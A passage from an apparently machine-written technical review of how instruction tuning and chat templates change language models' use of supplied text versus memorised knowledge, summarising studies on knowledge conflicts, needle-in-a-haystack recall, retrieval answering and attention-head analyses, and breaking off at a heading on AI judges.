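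$$\frac{a_c a_s}{\sqrt{2}}\,\big(v(c)-v(s)\big)^{\top}\big(e-p\big)$$

where $p$ lists the model's probabilities for the answers and $e$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. The bracket $e-p$ is the model's error, which shrinks as the model learns the example. The other bracket sets the direction. The push is positive when the context is the better clue and negative when the subject is.

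The proof rests on several assumptions:

- The model starts with equal attention on the context and the subject, and none on the relation.
- Training changes only where attention goes, while the scores $v(\cdot)$ stay fixed.
- There are at least as many context-critical examples as redundant ones.
- All subjects share one component in their internal representations and all context words share another. Apart from that, the tokens are unrelated.
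- Examples of the same kind start with the same strengths of clue, and each pair of subject and answer appears only once.

Under these assumptions, there is a learning rate at which the first training step moves attention towards the context and the second moves it back towards the subject. The team then considers a knowledge conflict, in which the context supports answer $c$ and parametric knowledge supports answer $a$. The model's preference for the context is

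$$M=\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_a}$$

and it is higher after the first step than either before training or after the second step.

The theorem shows that the reversal can happen, but gives little indication of how large it will be in a real model. It covers only two steps, and its proof chooses a learning rate that makes the first step large enough for the result to hold. In Llama-2-7B, average attention to the context rose and then fell during tuning on Alpaca, though Goyal and colleagues don't claim that this caused the change in the model's answers.

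Two further results bring the theory closer to ordinary tuning. Adding memorised facts without context to the training data strengthens the push towards the subject but doesn't change the push towards the context. If training can also change $v(\cdot)$, the model starts to memorise the answers to context-critical examples. For example, once it has memorised that Emmy played the violin, the passage about her becomes redundant too.

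### How well the remedies work

Dropping the redundant examples worked best, but it lowered scores on the standard benchmarks. It also can't be done with many instruction datasets, because they don't store the supplied text separately from the question.

Another option is to add counterfactual examples, in which the passage contradicts what the model has learned and the reference answer follows the passage. If the passage gives Chiang Mai as the capital of Thailand, for instance, recalling "Bangkok" increases the loss. The team added counterfactual question-answering examples to Alpaca, equal in number to 10% of the dataset. Context reliance improved markedly on the biographies but not on the quotations, which pose a different kind of conflict. Accuracy on SQuAD, where the passages agree with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%. With TULU, the added examples made up only 1% of the data and had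 little effect, good or bad.

The third remedy is a form of regularisation that restricts which weights training can change. The team updated only the query and key weights, which decide where attention goes, and froze the rest, including the value weights, which help determine what each token contributes. According to the theory, this should stop the model from memorising new answers during tuning. Context reliance improved on the world facts but not on the biographies or quotations, and the restriction could also reduce benchmark scores. In the published abstract, Goyal and colleagues call the gains from their remedies "limited but insightful".

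*Dancing in Chains* (2024) found a similar trade-off when it further tuned Vicuna-7B, an early open chat model, on tasks that depend on a supplied text. The model became more faithful to the text, but its scores for following instructions fell by 37.9%. Shorter answers explain only part of this drop, because scores also fell considerably among answers of similar length. The gain in task performance may also partly reflect learning the researchers' prompt format, which Vicuna hadn't known beforehand. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) nevertheless adopts counterfactual training for models that answer from search results, a narrower use in which the main task is to follow the supplied text.

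### Training with and without supplied text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, tested the role of supplied text more directly. They trained two versions of each base model on 29,000 instruction examples, one with relevant passages that an earlier project had attached and one without them. Both versions then answered questions from 11 test sets with passages provided. Most scores are the percentage of outputs that contain the right answer. The last two columns cover one of these sets, in which the passages contradict well-known facts.

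| Base model | All tests: trained without passages | All tests: trained with passages | Conflict test: trained without passages | Conflict test: trained with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

Lee and colleagues describe this as better grounding, though the scores mostly measure comprehension and context reliance. Not every score improved; Llama 2, for example, dropped from 69.8 to 60.2 on one set of factual questions. But all three models improved greatly on the conflict test, and larger models improved too. When the team trained only a small set of added weights in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, training with passages raised the conflict score from 65.2 to 83.1.

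The benefit depended on leaving the passages out of the loss. When the team trained Llama 3.1 to predict the passages in its prompt as well as the answer, its average score was 50.3, compared with 61.2 when the loss covered only the answer. On the conflict test it scored 33.6 instead of 72.1, much worse than after training without any passages. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict a passage stores the content in its weights, whereas a model trained to predict only the answer learns to use the passage.

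Models trained with passages did worse when they had to answer without any. To find out why, the team made a second version of the training data with false answers and passages that supported them. The model trained on the false answers alone forgot more of its original knowledge and learned more of the falsehoods than the model that also saw the passages. The model trained with passages also made better use of passages at test time, whether they were true or false. On seven general tests of language and reasoning, the two versions of Llama 3.1 trained on the original data scored almost the same, 68.4 when trained with passages and 68.2 when trained without them.

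This result may be consistent with the theory of Goyal and colleagues, although the two seem to conflict. The original passages mostly agreed with what the models already knew, and the theory predicts that such examples eventually push a model towards recall. But Lee and colleagues compared two finished models, so training with passages could have raised context reliance, then lowered it somewhat, and still left it above the level reached without passages. The theory also predicts that examples without passages add to the push towards recall. Since both models had been tuned, the comparison can't show whether training without passages made a model worse at using context than its base model.

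Most developers need a model that works both with and without a supplied passage. When Lee and colleagues varied the share of training examples with passages but kept the total number fixed, an even split gave the best balance. Keeping two separate models, and choosing between them according to whether the prompt included a passage, worked slightly better. The pair averaged 56.7 across tests with and without passages, compared with 55.6 for a single mixed model.

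### Models newer than Llama 2

Newer models also tend to follow contradictory text less after tuning, but there is much less evidence that their reliance on context rises first. Goyal and colleagues give examples in which ChatGPT, running GPT-4o and o1-mini, ignored a supplied text despite an explicit instruction to rely on it. These examples can't show when in training the problem arose.

*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters. The researchers put a false statement before each question, such as a reminder that London is the capital of France, and tested only facts that the model got right without the statement. For most models and most styles of statement, the base version accepted the falsehood at least as often as the tuned version. Qwen3-8B was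 an exception, as its tuned version accepted falsehoods 18.1% more often than its base version.

These were single sentences rather than documents, and the form of the text seems to matter a lot. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports that tuned models rely on context much less than base models when the context is a terse false fact, but hardly any less when it is a coherent passage. Instruction tuning may not be the only cause, since the released versions of such models have also had further training.

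The study closest to a repeat of the original experiment found no large fall. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein, 2026) tested Llama-3.2-1B on the same conflict questions throughout instruction tuning and DPO, and the model's accuracy stayed at roughly 80–90%. The study saved a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps during instruction tuning, so it could have missed a brief early peak, but not a lasting fall to the 35% seen in Llama 2.

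## Does the chat format make models worse at finding information in a text?

Base and tuned models usually differ in the format of their prompts as well as in their weights. A base model gets plain text, while a tuned model gets its prompt inside a chat template. Suppose a user pastes in a licence and asks whether the licensee needs consent to sublicense. The chat software joins everything into one string for the model to continue:

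1. a marker that opens the user's turn
2. the licence, followed by the question
3. a marker that closes the user's turn and opens the assistant's

The model writes its answer after the last marker. Many templates also mark off a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Pretraining text contains few of these markers, so a model learns what to do with them almost entirely from its tuning examples. If tuning teaches it to pay less attention to the user's text, that habit could disappear when the markers are removed.

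### The needle test with and without a template

Researchers at UCLA looked for such a habit in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*. They compared the base and tuned versions of eight open models from five families, including Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, and ran each tuned version with and without its chat template. Each model took 400 needle tests, one for each combination of 20 text lengths and 20 positions for the hidden sentence. The score was recall, the share of the hidden sentence's keywords that appeared in the output. They also supplied the opening words of the answer, up to "is", so that even a base model only had to fill in the missing information.

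All eight tuned models had lower recall with the chat template than without it. One of the two Mistral models dropped the most, from 99.3% to 84.7%. Four others lost between 2.5 and 5 points, and three lost less than one. Without the template, the tuned models did about as well as their base versions. None was more than 3 points worse, and the one with the longest context window was much better, at 98.2% compared with 86.9% for its base version.

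The weights are the same with and without the template, so these models can still find the sentence after tuning. The template changes what they do by default, and this still affects users because chat software always applies it.

The test was too easy to show much else. Four of the eight base models, including both Mistral models, had perfect recall, and three more were close to 99%. On a harder test, tuned models might fall behind their base versions even without the template.

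Text length may also matter. Meta's developers noticed that Llama 3 got worse at handling long texts after supervised tuning, and attributed this to a lack of long training examples. The UCLA team disagrees, because Llama 2, which can take only about 4,000 tokens, was affected too. But when the team capped the texts at 4,096 tokens in a later test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had perfect recall with a chat template on. The recall it lost in the first comparison was therefore probably mostly on longer texts, as expected if Meta's explanation is right.

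A much larger drop appears in hybrid models, which replace some of the usual attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. In *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues tuned such models on examples of step-by-step reasoning. HypeNet-9B's recall on one needle test with 256,000-token texts fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. The UCLA result comes from models with ordinary attention, so removing the template may not restore a hybrid model's recall.

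### Where the attention goes

According to the UCLA team, tuned models learn to give less attention to words marked as the user's and more to words marked as the assistant's. The published abstract of *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* traces this to training examples in which the answer barely depends on the user's message. A model asked for a poem about autumn, for example, needs only a few words of the prompt and then relies mostly on the lines it has already written. When most examples are like this, a model may learn to give less weight to user text in general. Goyal and colleagues also attribute the problem to examples that don't require the supplied text, but their explanation doesn't involve the chat template.

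To check this, the team examined Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct just after the word "is", where the model is about to name the hidden information. In a middle layer, they chose the attention head that gave the most weight to the user's text and added up its weights on each part of the prompt. With the template, the user's share fell in both models, and much of the attention went to the markers. Some of this drop is expected, because attention weights add up to one and any extra token takes a share, but the user's share still fell when the team left the markers out of the calculation.

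The lower attention could accompany the lower recall without causing it, so the team tried to reverse it. They did this by steering the attention weights:

$$\text{Att}'(x,y)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{Z}\,\text{Att}(x,y) & \text{if } y\in U\\[6pt]\dfrac{\alpha}{Z}\,\text{Att}(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\text{Att}(x,y)$ is the weight that token $x$ gives to token $y$, and $U$ is the set of the user's tokens. The factor $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight on everything else, and $Z$ rescales the weights so they add up to one again. If the user's text starts with 40% of the weight and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the other 60% shrinks to 30%, and the user's share rises to 40/70, or 57%.

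Steering raised the recall of Llama-2-13B-chat from 0.921 to 0.938. Without the chat template, recall was 0.958, so steering closed a little under half of the gap. The model's score on DROP, which also requires reasoning, fell slightly. Attention heads do several jobs, and stronger steering interferes more with their other jobs.

The rest of the gap could come from heads that the team didn't steer, from side effects of steering, or from some effect of the template unrelated to attention to the user's text. The improvement is also only weak evidence for the explanation, because directing more attention to a document might help any model find a sentence in it. A better test would also steer the model without its template. If recall rose just as much, steering would not be correcting a problem caused by the template.

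### A marker for requests that depend on the text

The team's second remedy was to teach the model during tuning when to focus on the user's text. They added a special token to the prompt of every training example whose answer depended heavily on that text. After tuning, a user can add the same token to a request about a document.

To pick out those examples, the team ran a small tuned model, TinyLlama-1.1B, over the training conversations and gave each answer a score:

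$$s(Y_m)=\frac{1}{|Y_m|}\sum_{y\in Y_m}\ \max_{h}\sum_{x\in X_1\cup\dots\cup X_m}\text{Att}_h(y,x)$$

$Y_m$ is the assistant's answer in turn $m$, and $X_1$ to $X_m$ are the user's messages up to that point. For each token $y$ in the answer, the inner sum gives head $h$'s total attention to the user's messages. The formula takes the highest total among the heads and then averages over the answer. Answers that scored above 0.6 counted as context-dependent. They made up only 10% of answers in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared, compared with 18% in UltraChat and 23% in WizardLM. With a threshold of 0.5, the shares range from 14% to 34%, and with 0.8, from 4% to 11%. The score measures only a small model's attention to the user's words, and a model may attend to a passage without needing it.

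The team then tuned several base models with and without the special token. In each cell of this table, the first number is for ordinary tuning and the second is for tuning and testing with the token. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness by having GPT-4 rate answers out of 10.

| Model and tuning data | Needle recall | SQuAD | DROP | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, ShareGPT | 0.34 → 0.70 | 76.8 → 79.1 | 33.9 → 33.9 | 6.5 → 5.7 |
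| Llama-2-7B, UltraChat | 0.99 → 0.97 | 83.8 → 85.8 | 37.9 → 37.6 | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| Llama-2-7B, WizardLM | 0.74 → 0.93 | 82.9 → 83.1 | 34.1 → 34.4 | 5.8 → 6.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, ShareGPT | 0.90 → 0.94 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 42.2 → 43.2 | 7.4 → 7.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, UltraChat | 1.00 → 1.00 | 85.1 → 86.3 | 51.0 → 50.2 | 7.2 → 6.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, WizardLM | 0.98 → 0.99 | 88.3 → 88.5 | 46.9 → 47.9 | 7.1 → 7.5 |

The token helped most where recall had been poor. Llama-2-7B tuned on ShareGPT found twice as many keywords with it, but lost almost a point on MT-Bench. Llama-3-8B and TinyLlama already had perfect recall after ordinary tuning on UltraChat, so neither could improve. All the SQuAD scores rose, by at most 3 points. These results are easier to trust than the SQuAD results in the InstructGPT paper, because the team used only answerable questions and counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference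 answer.

Part of the drop in MT-Bench scores may be avoidable, because the team left the token on for every question, even those without a document, and a user could leave it off for those. The token may also affect the model's style. If the marked examples share a style, the model can learn to associate the token with it, and the team warns that this is more likely when the examples are few and unusual.

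The first two rows of the table also suggest that the template is not harmful in itself. With the same template and maximum text length, Llama-2-7B had a recall of 0.34 after ordinary tuning on ShareGPT and 0.99 after ordinary tuning on UltraChat. The difference must come from the tuning data. UltraChat has a larger share of context-dependent answers (18%, compared with 10% for ShareGPT), which fits the team's explanation. Lee and colleagues likewise report that models attend more strongly to supplied text after training with passages. But the two datasets differ in many other ways, and the difference between 10% and 18% does not obviously explain such a large gap in recall.

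### Answering from search results

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search tool fetches passages that may or may not contain the answer, and the model has to work out which passages to use as well as find the relevant sentence. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) found that base models were better at this than finished chat models.

The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B on Natural Questions and TriviaQA, with between one and ten short Wikipedia passages in each prompt. Each model had to extract the answer from a passage, or reply "NO-RES" if none of them contained it. An answer counted as correct if it included the reference answer. When neither version used a chat template, the base version scored higher than the instruction-tuned version in 51 of the 56 comparisons. The five exceptions were all for Mistral on Natural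 Questions, with three or more passages.

Cuconasu and colleagues also tested the models without passages, using a slightly different instruction. These are the percentages of correct answers on TriviaQA with no passages and with ten (Falcon's tuned version has no fixed template):

| Model | Base: none → ten | Tuned, no template: none → ten | Tuned, with template: none → ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 55.6 → 63.9 | 37.3 → 49.0 | 41.7 → 25.7 |
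| Llama 3 8B | 57.4 → 65.1 | 25.5 → 58.6 | 54.9 → 50.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.7 → 65.9 | 47.2 → 60.6 | 49.3 → 58.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 41.1 → 48.2 | 27.8 → 39.3 | – |

On TriviaQA, the base models were already well ahead of the untemplated chat models without any passages. Adding ten passages helped the chat models more in all four families, though they also had more room to improve. Most of the base models' lead therefore seems to come from what they remembered, or how readily they said it, rather than from better use of the passages. On Natural Questions, the passages helped the chat model more for Mistral and Falcon, and the base model more for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

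The results with a single passage support the same conclusion. That passage contained the answer to only 39% of the TriviaQA questions, yet the Llama 2 base model got 56% right, so it must have answered many from parametric knowledge. It seldom followed the instruction to reply "NO-RES" when the passage lacked the answer. Llama 2's chat version, without its template, did so 30% of the time. The accuracy score counts a correct guess from memory as a success and a proper "NO-RES" as a failure, so it penalises a model for following the instruction.

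When Cuconasu and colleagues removed the "NO-RES" option, the gap between the base and untemplated chat versions of Llama 2 shrank from 15 points to 7 on TriviaQA with ten passages. The base versions of the other three models also stayed ahead on TriviaQA. The researchers conclude that tuning makes models more trustworthy but less accurate at this task. In an earlier experiment by the same group, the supplied passages always included one with the answer, and tuned models did slightly better than base models.

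In a second version of the test, the model had to quote a passage in support of its answer, and the prompt included one worked example. The base models beat their tuned versions in every comparison. On Natural Questions with ten passages, Mistral's base model led by 4 points, after trailing by 6 in the first version. The worked example probably helped the base models most, so Mistral's earlier exception may have had more to do with the prompt than with the base model's ability to find information in the passages.

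An older study, *Shall We Pretrain Autoregressive Language Models with Retrieval?* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2023), found that tuning helped. Wang and colleagues tuned two large models on 128,000 examples of instructions and conversations, then tested them on Natural Questions with retrieved text but no worked examples. A GPT-style model's score rose from 24.4 to 29.8, and the score of a model pretrained with a retrieval system rose from 25.9 to 31.2. Different scoring rules may explain much of the disagreement with Cuconasu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer, so a base model that gave the right answer and then kept generating text got no credit. Cuconasu and colleagues used a more lenient rule that would have counted the same output as correct.

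### When removing the template does harm

Cuconasu and colleagues found that tuned models did better without their templates in most of their tests, as in the needle tests. They attribute this to long-winded answers. On Natural Questions, the model could write only 15 tokens, and an opening such as "Based on the provided documents, the answer is" uses more than half of them. With its template, Llama 2 got 0.5% of these questions right when it had five passages and 13% when it had none, so poor reading alone can't explain the near-zero score.

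The length limit doesn't explain everything, however. On TriviaQA, where the limit was 50 tokens, the template still lowered Llama 2's score a lot. One question asked who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series. The first passage named Danny DeVito as the choice for a film and Burgess Meredith as the actor from the 1960s series. The base model correctly answered "Burgess Meredith", while the chat model with its template answered "Danny DeVito", which was wrong even though it fit within the limit.

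Llama 3 was different. On TriviaQA with one to four passages, its tuned version got at most 4% right without the template and between 16% and 31% with it. Cuconasu and colleagues found that without the template, it responded to short prompts with random text. But with eight passages, it got 52% right without the template and 44% with it. The results with one to four passages seem to contradict the UCLA study, in which Llama 3 found needles at least as well without its template as with it.

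The two tests differed, though. The UCLA team wrote the beginning of the answer, so the model didn't have to infer that it should reply. Most of their texts were also much longer than four short passages, and Llama 3 did better with longer prompts in the other study too. Cuconasu and colleagues compressed their models to 4 bits per weight, which may have made the models less robust. The template signals to a tuned model that it should answer. Removing the template can help when the rest of the prompt makes that clear, but otherwise the model may not answer at all.

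The template can also change the task. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) discusses this in tests of whether a model can recite its training data. The model recites far less when the template makes it begin a new reply with the rest of a passage than when it simply continues the passage from its opening. Something similar may happen in the needle test. Without a template, the prompt is a document that has begun to repeat one of its own sentences, and language models are very good at finishing such repetitions. The template turns the same words into the start of an assistant's reply. Part of the drop in recall may reflect this change rather than a learned tendency to neglect the user.

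The chat template can also lower accuracy on tasks with no document to read. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) tested six models on 200 mathematics questions, with one worked example in each prompt, and all six were less accurate with the template. A lower score with the template therefore isn't by itself evidence that a model is failing to use a document.

Switching the chat template on and off is still a useful way to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its format, as argued in *As a Language Model* (2026), a study of how models talk about themselves. The method works only for tuned models. When *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) put chat markers around prompts for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, the model produced gibberish because it had never learned what the markers meant.

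## When a tuned model overrides the text, has it lost an ability?

Suppose a tuned model is given a text in which Lionel Messi plays basketball, but still answers "football" when asked his sport. Training may have damaged the parts of the network that carry information from the text to the answer. Alternatively, those parts may still work but have less influence relative to the facts stored in the model, so the model could still follow the text under other conditions. Researchers have tried to distinguish between these explanations by rewording the false claim and by examining the models' internals.

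### A bare sentence and a full passage

The experiments in *Rewired or Gated?* compare base and tuned versions of three small models. They use 764 false facts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, about athletes' sports, official languages, company headquarters and capital cities. In one version of the test, the prompt states that the capital of Russia is Tokyo, then repeats the opening of that sentence for the model to finish. In the other, a whole passage supports the false claim with invented evidence, such as a royal palace in Tokyo, and ends with a question. These are the rates of context reliance:

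| Model | Bare sentence: base → tuned | Passage: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 0.26 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.65 → 0.22 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.87 → 0.37 | 1.00 → 0.99 |

Both versions of each model received the same tokens, with no chat template, so the difference must come from the weights. After tuning, some models more often gave neither the false answer nor the true one, but Gemma did this on only 48 of 870 prompts, far too few to explain a fall of 50 points.

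When given a full passage, the tuned models repeated its false answer 88–99% of the time. They could clearly still take an answer from a text that contradicts what they learned in training. The passages made this easy, though, because each one contained the false answer three to five times.

### The attention heads behind the choice

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that decide between the text and memory. They started from the difference between two of the model's scores:

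$$L=z_{\text{text}}-z_{\text{memory}}$$

Here $z_{\text{text}}$ is the score for the answer in the text ("Tokyo") and $z_{\text{memory}}$ is the score for the remembered answer ("Moscow"). For each head, they calculated how much $L$ would change if the head's output changed slightly. Context heads push $L$ up and memory heads push it down. Many heads do some of both, so a second measure places each head on a scale:

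$$S=\frac{c-m}{|c|+|m|}$$

where $c$ is the head's pull towards the text's answer and $m$ is its pull towards the remembered one. A head with $S=1$ supports only the text, and a head with $S=-1$ supports only memory.

To compare a base model with its tuned version, the researchers listed the ten strongest context heads in each and divided the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. Sharing eight heads gives an overlap of 8/12, or 0.67, and sharing nine gives 9/11, or 0.82. Averaged over context heads and memory heads, the overlap was 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, whereas two random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. The researchers had decided in advance that an overlap above 0.6 would mean the heads were preserved and one below 0.3 would mean they were replaced, so Qwen is right at the upper threshold. Only two or three heads in each model switched between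 the context and memory roles.

A head can appear important without affecting the answer. To rule this out, the researchers switched off five heads at a time by replacing their outputs with average values, then measured context reliance again on the bare sentences:

| Model | Change without context heads: base / tuned | Change without memory heads: base / tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.31 / −0.10 | +0.08 / +0.04 |
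| Qwen-2.5-3B | −0.41 / −0.12 | +0.20 / +0.15 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −0.83 / −0.34 | +0.10 / +0.25 |

Switching off five random heads from the same layers changed reliance on the text by 0.03 or less on average. Switching off the five context heads had a smaller effect in the tuned models than in the base models, partly because the tuned models already relied less on the text. In tuned Gemma, it cut reliance from 0.37 to about 0.03, so those heads accounted for nearly all the reliance that remained after tuning. Strengthening the context heads made every model, base or tuned, follow the text more often.

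These results support the view that tuning reweighted the model's ability to use the text rather than removing it. If the ability were gone, the old context heads should no longer matter, and strengthening them should do little. But the results don't explain very well how tuning lowered reliance on the text. If tuning had simply strengthened the memory heads, switching them off should restore all the lost reliance. Doing so restored half of it in Gemma, about a third in Qwen and a tenth in Llama, and also raised reliance in the base models. The average value of $S$ barely changed either, by −0.046 at most on a scale from −1 to 1. The connections between components changed more than the heads did, with an overlap of 0.61 in Llama, 0.54 in Gemma and 0.39 in Qwen.

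*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gives independent support. The researchers fine-tuned chat versions of Llama-3.1, Mistral-v0.3 and Gemma-2 to answer from either the text or memory, as instructed, and the models did so correctly 85–95% of the time. In each model, a single direction in the internal activity of one layer determined which source the model used. Adjusting the same direction also changed which source was used by chat models without this fine-tuning and by base models. This suggests that chat training kept the original mechanism rather than replacing it.

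### How far these results reach

All the models in the circuit comparison are small, and every answer is a single token. About 70% of the facts for Llama and Qwen concern athletes and their sports. Copying "basketball" from a sentence requires very little reading comprehension, so a tuned model could pass this test and still have become worse at combining two clauses of a contract. The comparison also cannot separate the effects of supervised tuning from those of later preference training.

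The roles of individual heads may be less stable than the overlap suggests. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites earlier work in which context heads and memory heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. In the circuit comparison, however, base and tuned models still shared eight to ten of their top ten heads when full passages replaced the bare sentences.

The bare-sentence prompt also repeats its own opening, much like the needle test without a template. Part of the fall in reliance may therefore reflect a weaker tendency to copy rather than a change in how much weight the model gives the text.

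In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) showed 15 models the same word four times, with other words in between, and asked each time whether it named something living. By the fourth time, every base model favoured the correct label much more strongly. Most tuned models gained less, and two favoured it less than they had at first. Most models of both kinds still directed extra attention to the earlier occurrences.

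Ren and Wang then switched off the ten heads whose attention best predicted this gain. In the base version of Llama 3, the gain fell from 6.89 to 2.62 on a log-probability scale, but in the tuned version it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. This result is less consistent with the idea that both versions use the same heads at different strengths. It suggests that a later step in tuned models filters out what those heads retrieve. Part of the difference could come from the chat template, which Ren and Wang used only for the tuned models.

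### How strongly misleading text pulls

Users don't always state a false belief as a bare fact. Du and colleagues wrote each of 3,462 false facts in 19 ways, for a total of 65,778 statements, and found that base models usually accept false statements at least as often as tuned ones. After each statement, they asked two questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. A model counted as accepting the falsehood only if it answered "no" to the first and "yes" to the second, so always answering "no" couldn't affect the result. They left out two of their 18 models, which had answered fewer than 10% of the factual questions correctly when given no statement.

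On average across the models, false claims were more persuasive than usual when they cited an authority, used formal language or told the model to remember something. Claims such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London" and claims containing "might" were less persuasive. In three of the models, the difference between base and tuned versions was largest for statements that expressed certainty or doubt. It's sensible to give less weight to hearsay and guesses, but the models were also unusually easy to persuade with sentences written as if for a child.

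Qwen3-8B was the exception, so tuning doesn't always reduce context reliance. Each version of a model was tested only on facts it had already learned, so the two versions may have received somewhat different questions.

A sentence can also mislead a model without contradicting anything. Contextual entrainment is a language model's tendency to give a higher probability to words that already appeared in the prompt, even irrelevant ones. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, measured this for whole sentences. They placed either a true but irrelevant sentence ("Paris is part of France") or a false one ("Tokyo is part of France") before a question such as which country Tokyo is in. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column gives the pull of the irrelevant sentence, measured as the average rise in the log-probability of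 its tokens as a reply.

| Model | No added sentence | Irrelevant sentence | False sentence | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0 | 7.6 | 29.3 | 2.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 80.8 | 74.3 | 69.0 | 2.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4 | 44.7 | 22.4 | 2.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 79.2 | 73.0 | 55.3 | 2.14 |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4 | 54.4 | 38.1 | 1.67 |
| Mistral-7B, tuned | 80.8 | 81.4 | 64.6 | 1.48 |

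In both versions of Llama, adding the irrelevant sentence to the context made each token in that sentence about eight times as probable. But it lowered the base version's accuracy by 35 points and the tuned version's by only 6. Because the effect on token probabilities was equally strong in both, this again looks like a change in how the model weighs the text, with no sign that the tuned model fails to process it.

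Some of the improvement is probably due to format. The base version of Gemma did worse after a true sentence than after a false one. Trust in the text can't explain that, but the model may often have continued the prompt instead of answering. Liu and Chu also found no consistent benefit on opinion questions. After tuning, an added statement changed Gemma's opinions more often, but changed Llama's and Mistral's less often.

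The pull came largely from a few attention heads. When Liu and Chu switched off 2–4% of each model's heads, the pull fell by almost half on average. Accuracy on prompts containing the irrelevant sentence then rose from 75.6% to 81.0% in tuned Gemma and from 77.7% to 82.2% in tuned Llama.

### When is it right to override the text?

The added text in these tests was always false or irrelevant, so a model that ignored it got more answers right. Rejecting an unsupported claim that Tokyo is the capital of Russia is sound judgement. *Rewired or Gated?* describes the tuned models' behaviour as scepticism towards unsupported contradictions.

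But the same scepticism is a defect if the document is newer than the model. One real event in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) is Chelsea's FIFA Club World Cup win in July 2025, which a model trained before then can't have been trained on. If a search tool returns one line with the result and the model names an earlier winner, the user gets an outdated answer even though the right one was in the prompt.

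In the circuit comparison, the tuned models usually rejected a bare claim but accepted a fluent falsehood, so they seem to have judged the claim by its presentation. This is a poor way to tell true updates from false claims, because true updates often arrive as bare claims, in search snippets or database fields, and a liar can write a fluent passage. The researchers suggest presenting such updates with more supporting detail, but this would make a false claim more persuasive too.

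A recent document doesn't always conflict with a model's own answer, because the model may not have one if the event wasn't in its training data. *FutureBench* (2026) therefore tests each model without documents first. It has 1,827 questions about events before the models' training data ends and 1,802 about later ones, and it distinguishes an event's date from whether a model can answer questions about it unaided.

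Which source a model should follow also depends on the request. *Task Matters* tested the same conflicts between learned knowledge and supplied text in five tasks. In one example, a model has learned that debris from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A plausible passage attributes the grooves to Mars's gravity, and an implausible one attributes them to a dance party of tiny aliens. When the task was only to copy a sentence from the passage, the conflict made little difference. When the instruction was to answer from the passage alone, all six models did worse if the passage contradicted what they had learned. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with what it had learned.

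GPT-5.2 relied on the text too little in one task, but too much when told to use its own knowledge. In the second case, its accuracy fell from 89.2% with an agreeing passage to 71.8% with an implausible contradicting one and 33.7% with a plausible one. Training it to follow documents more often in general would fix the first error but could make the second worse. Adding a written explanation to the contradicting passage likewise helped models when they should use the text but hurt them when they should use memory.

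Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how much the instruction alone matters. He gave five recent chat models 100 questions, each with one false sentence as the document. When told to use only the document, all five followed it practically every time. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they still followed it at these rates:

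- GPT-5.5: 6%
- Claude Sonnet 4.6: 8%
- Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12%
- Llama 4 Maverick: 51%
- DeepSeek V3: 71%

Changing the instruction moved GPT-5.5 from 100% to 6%, with the same false sentence in its context. This is strong evidence that the tuned models can follow a contradicting text when asked. It doesn't show what tuning did to them, since the study includes no base models. Older models may be less flexible, since Llama 2's reliance on context fell during tuning even with the same kind of instruction.

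With no instruction about which source to trust, the five models followed the bare false sentence 85–99% of the time on average. Even for the best-known third of the facts, the lowest rate was 72%. Larger, newer models in ordinary chat use therefore don't seem to reject bare sentences as strongly as small tuned models do. The models followed the false sentence less often if they had already answered the question in an earlier turn. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 98% to 84%, and DeepSeek V3's was only 53%.

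GPT-5.5 was much better at ignoring a document on request than GPT-5.2 was in *Task Matters*. This difference may come more from the documents than from the models, because *Task Matters* used full passages, which are harder to ignore than a single sentence.

### AI judges that overrule the answer key

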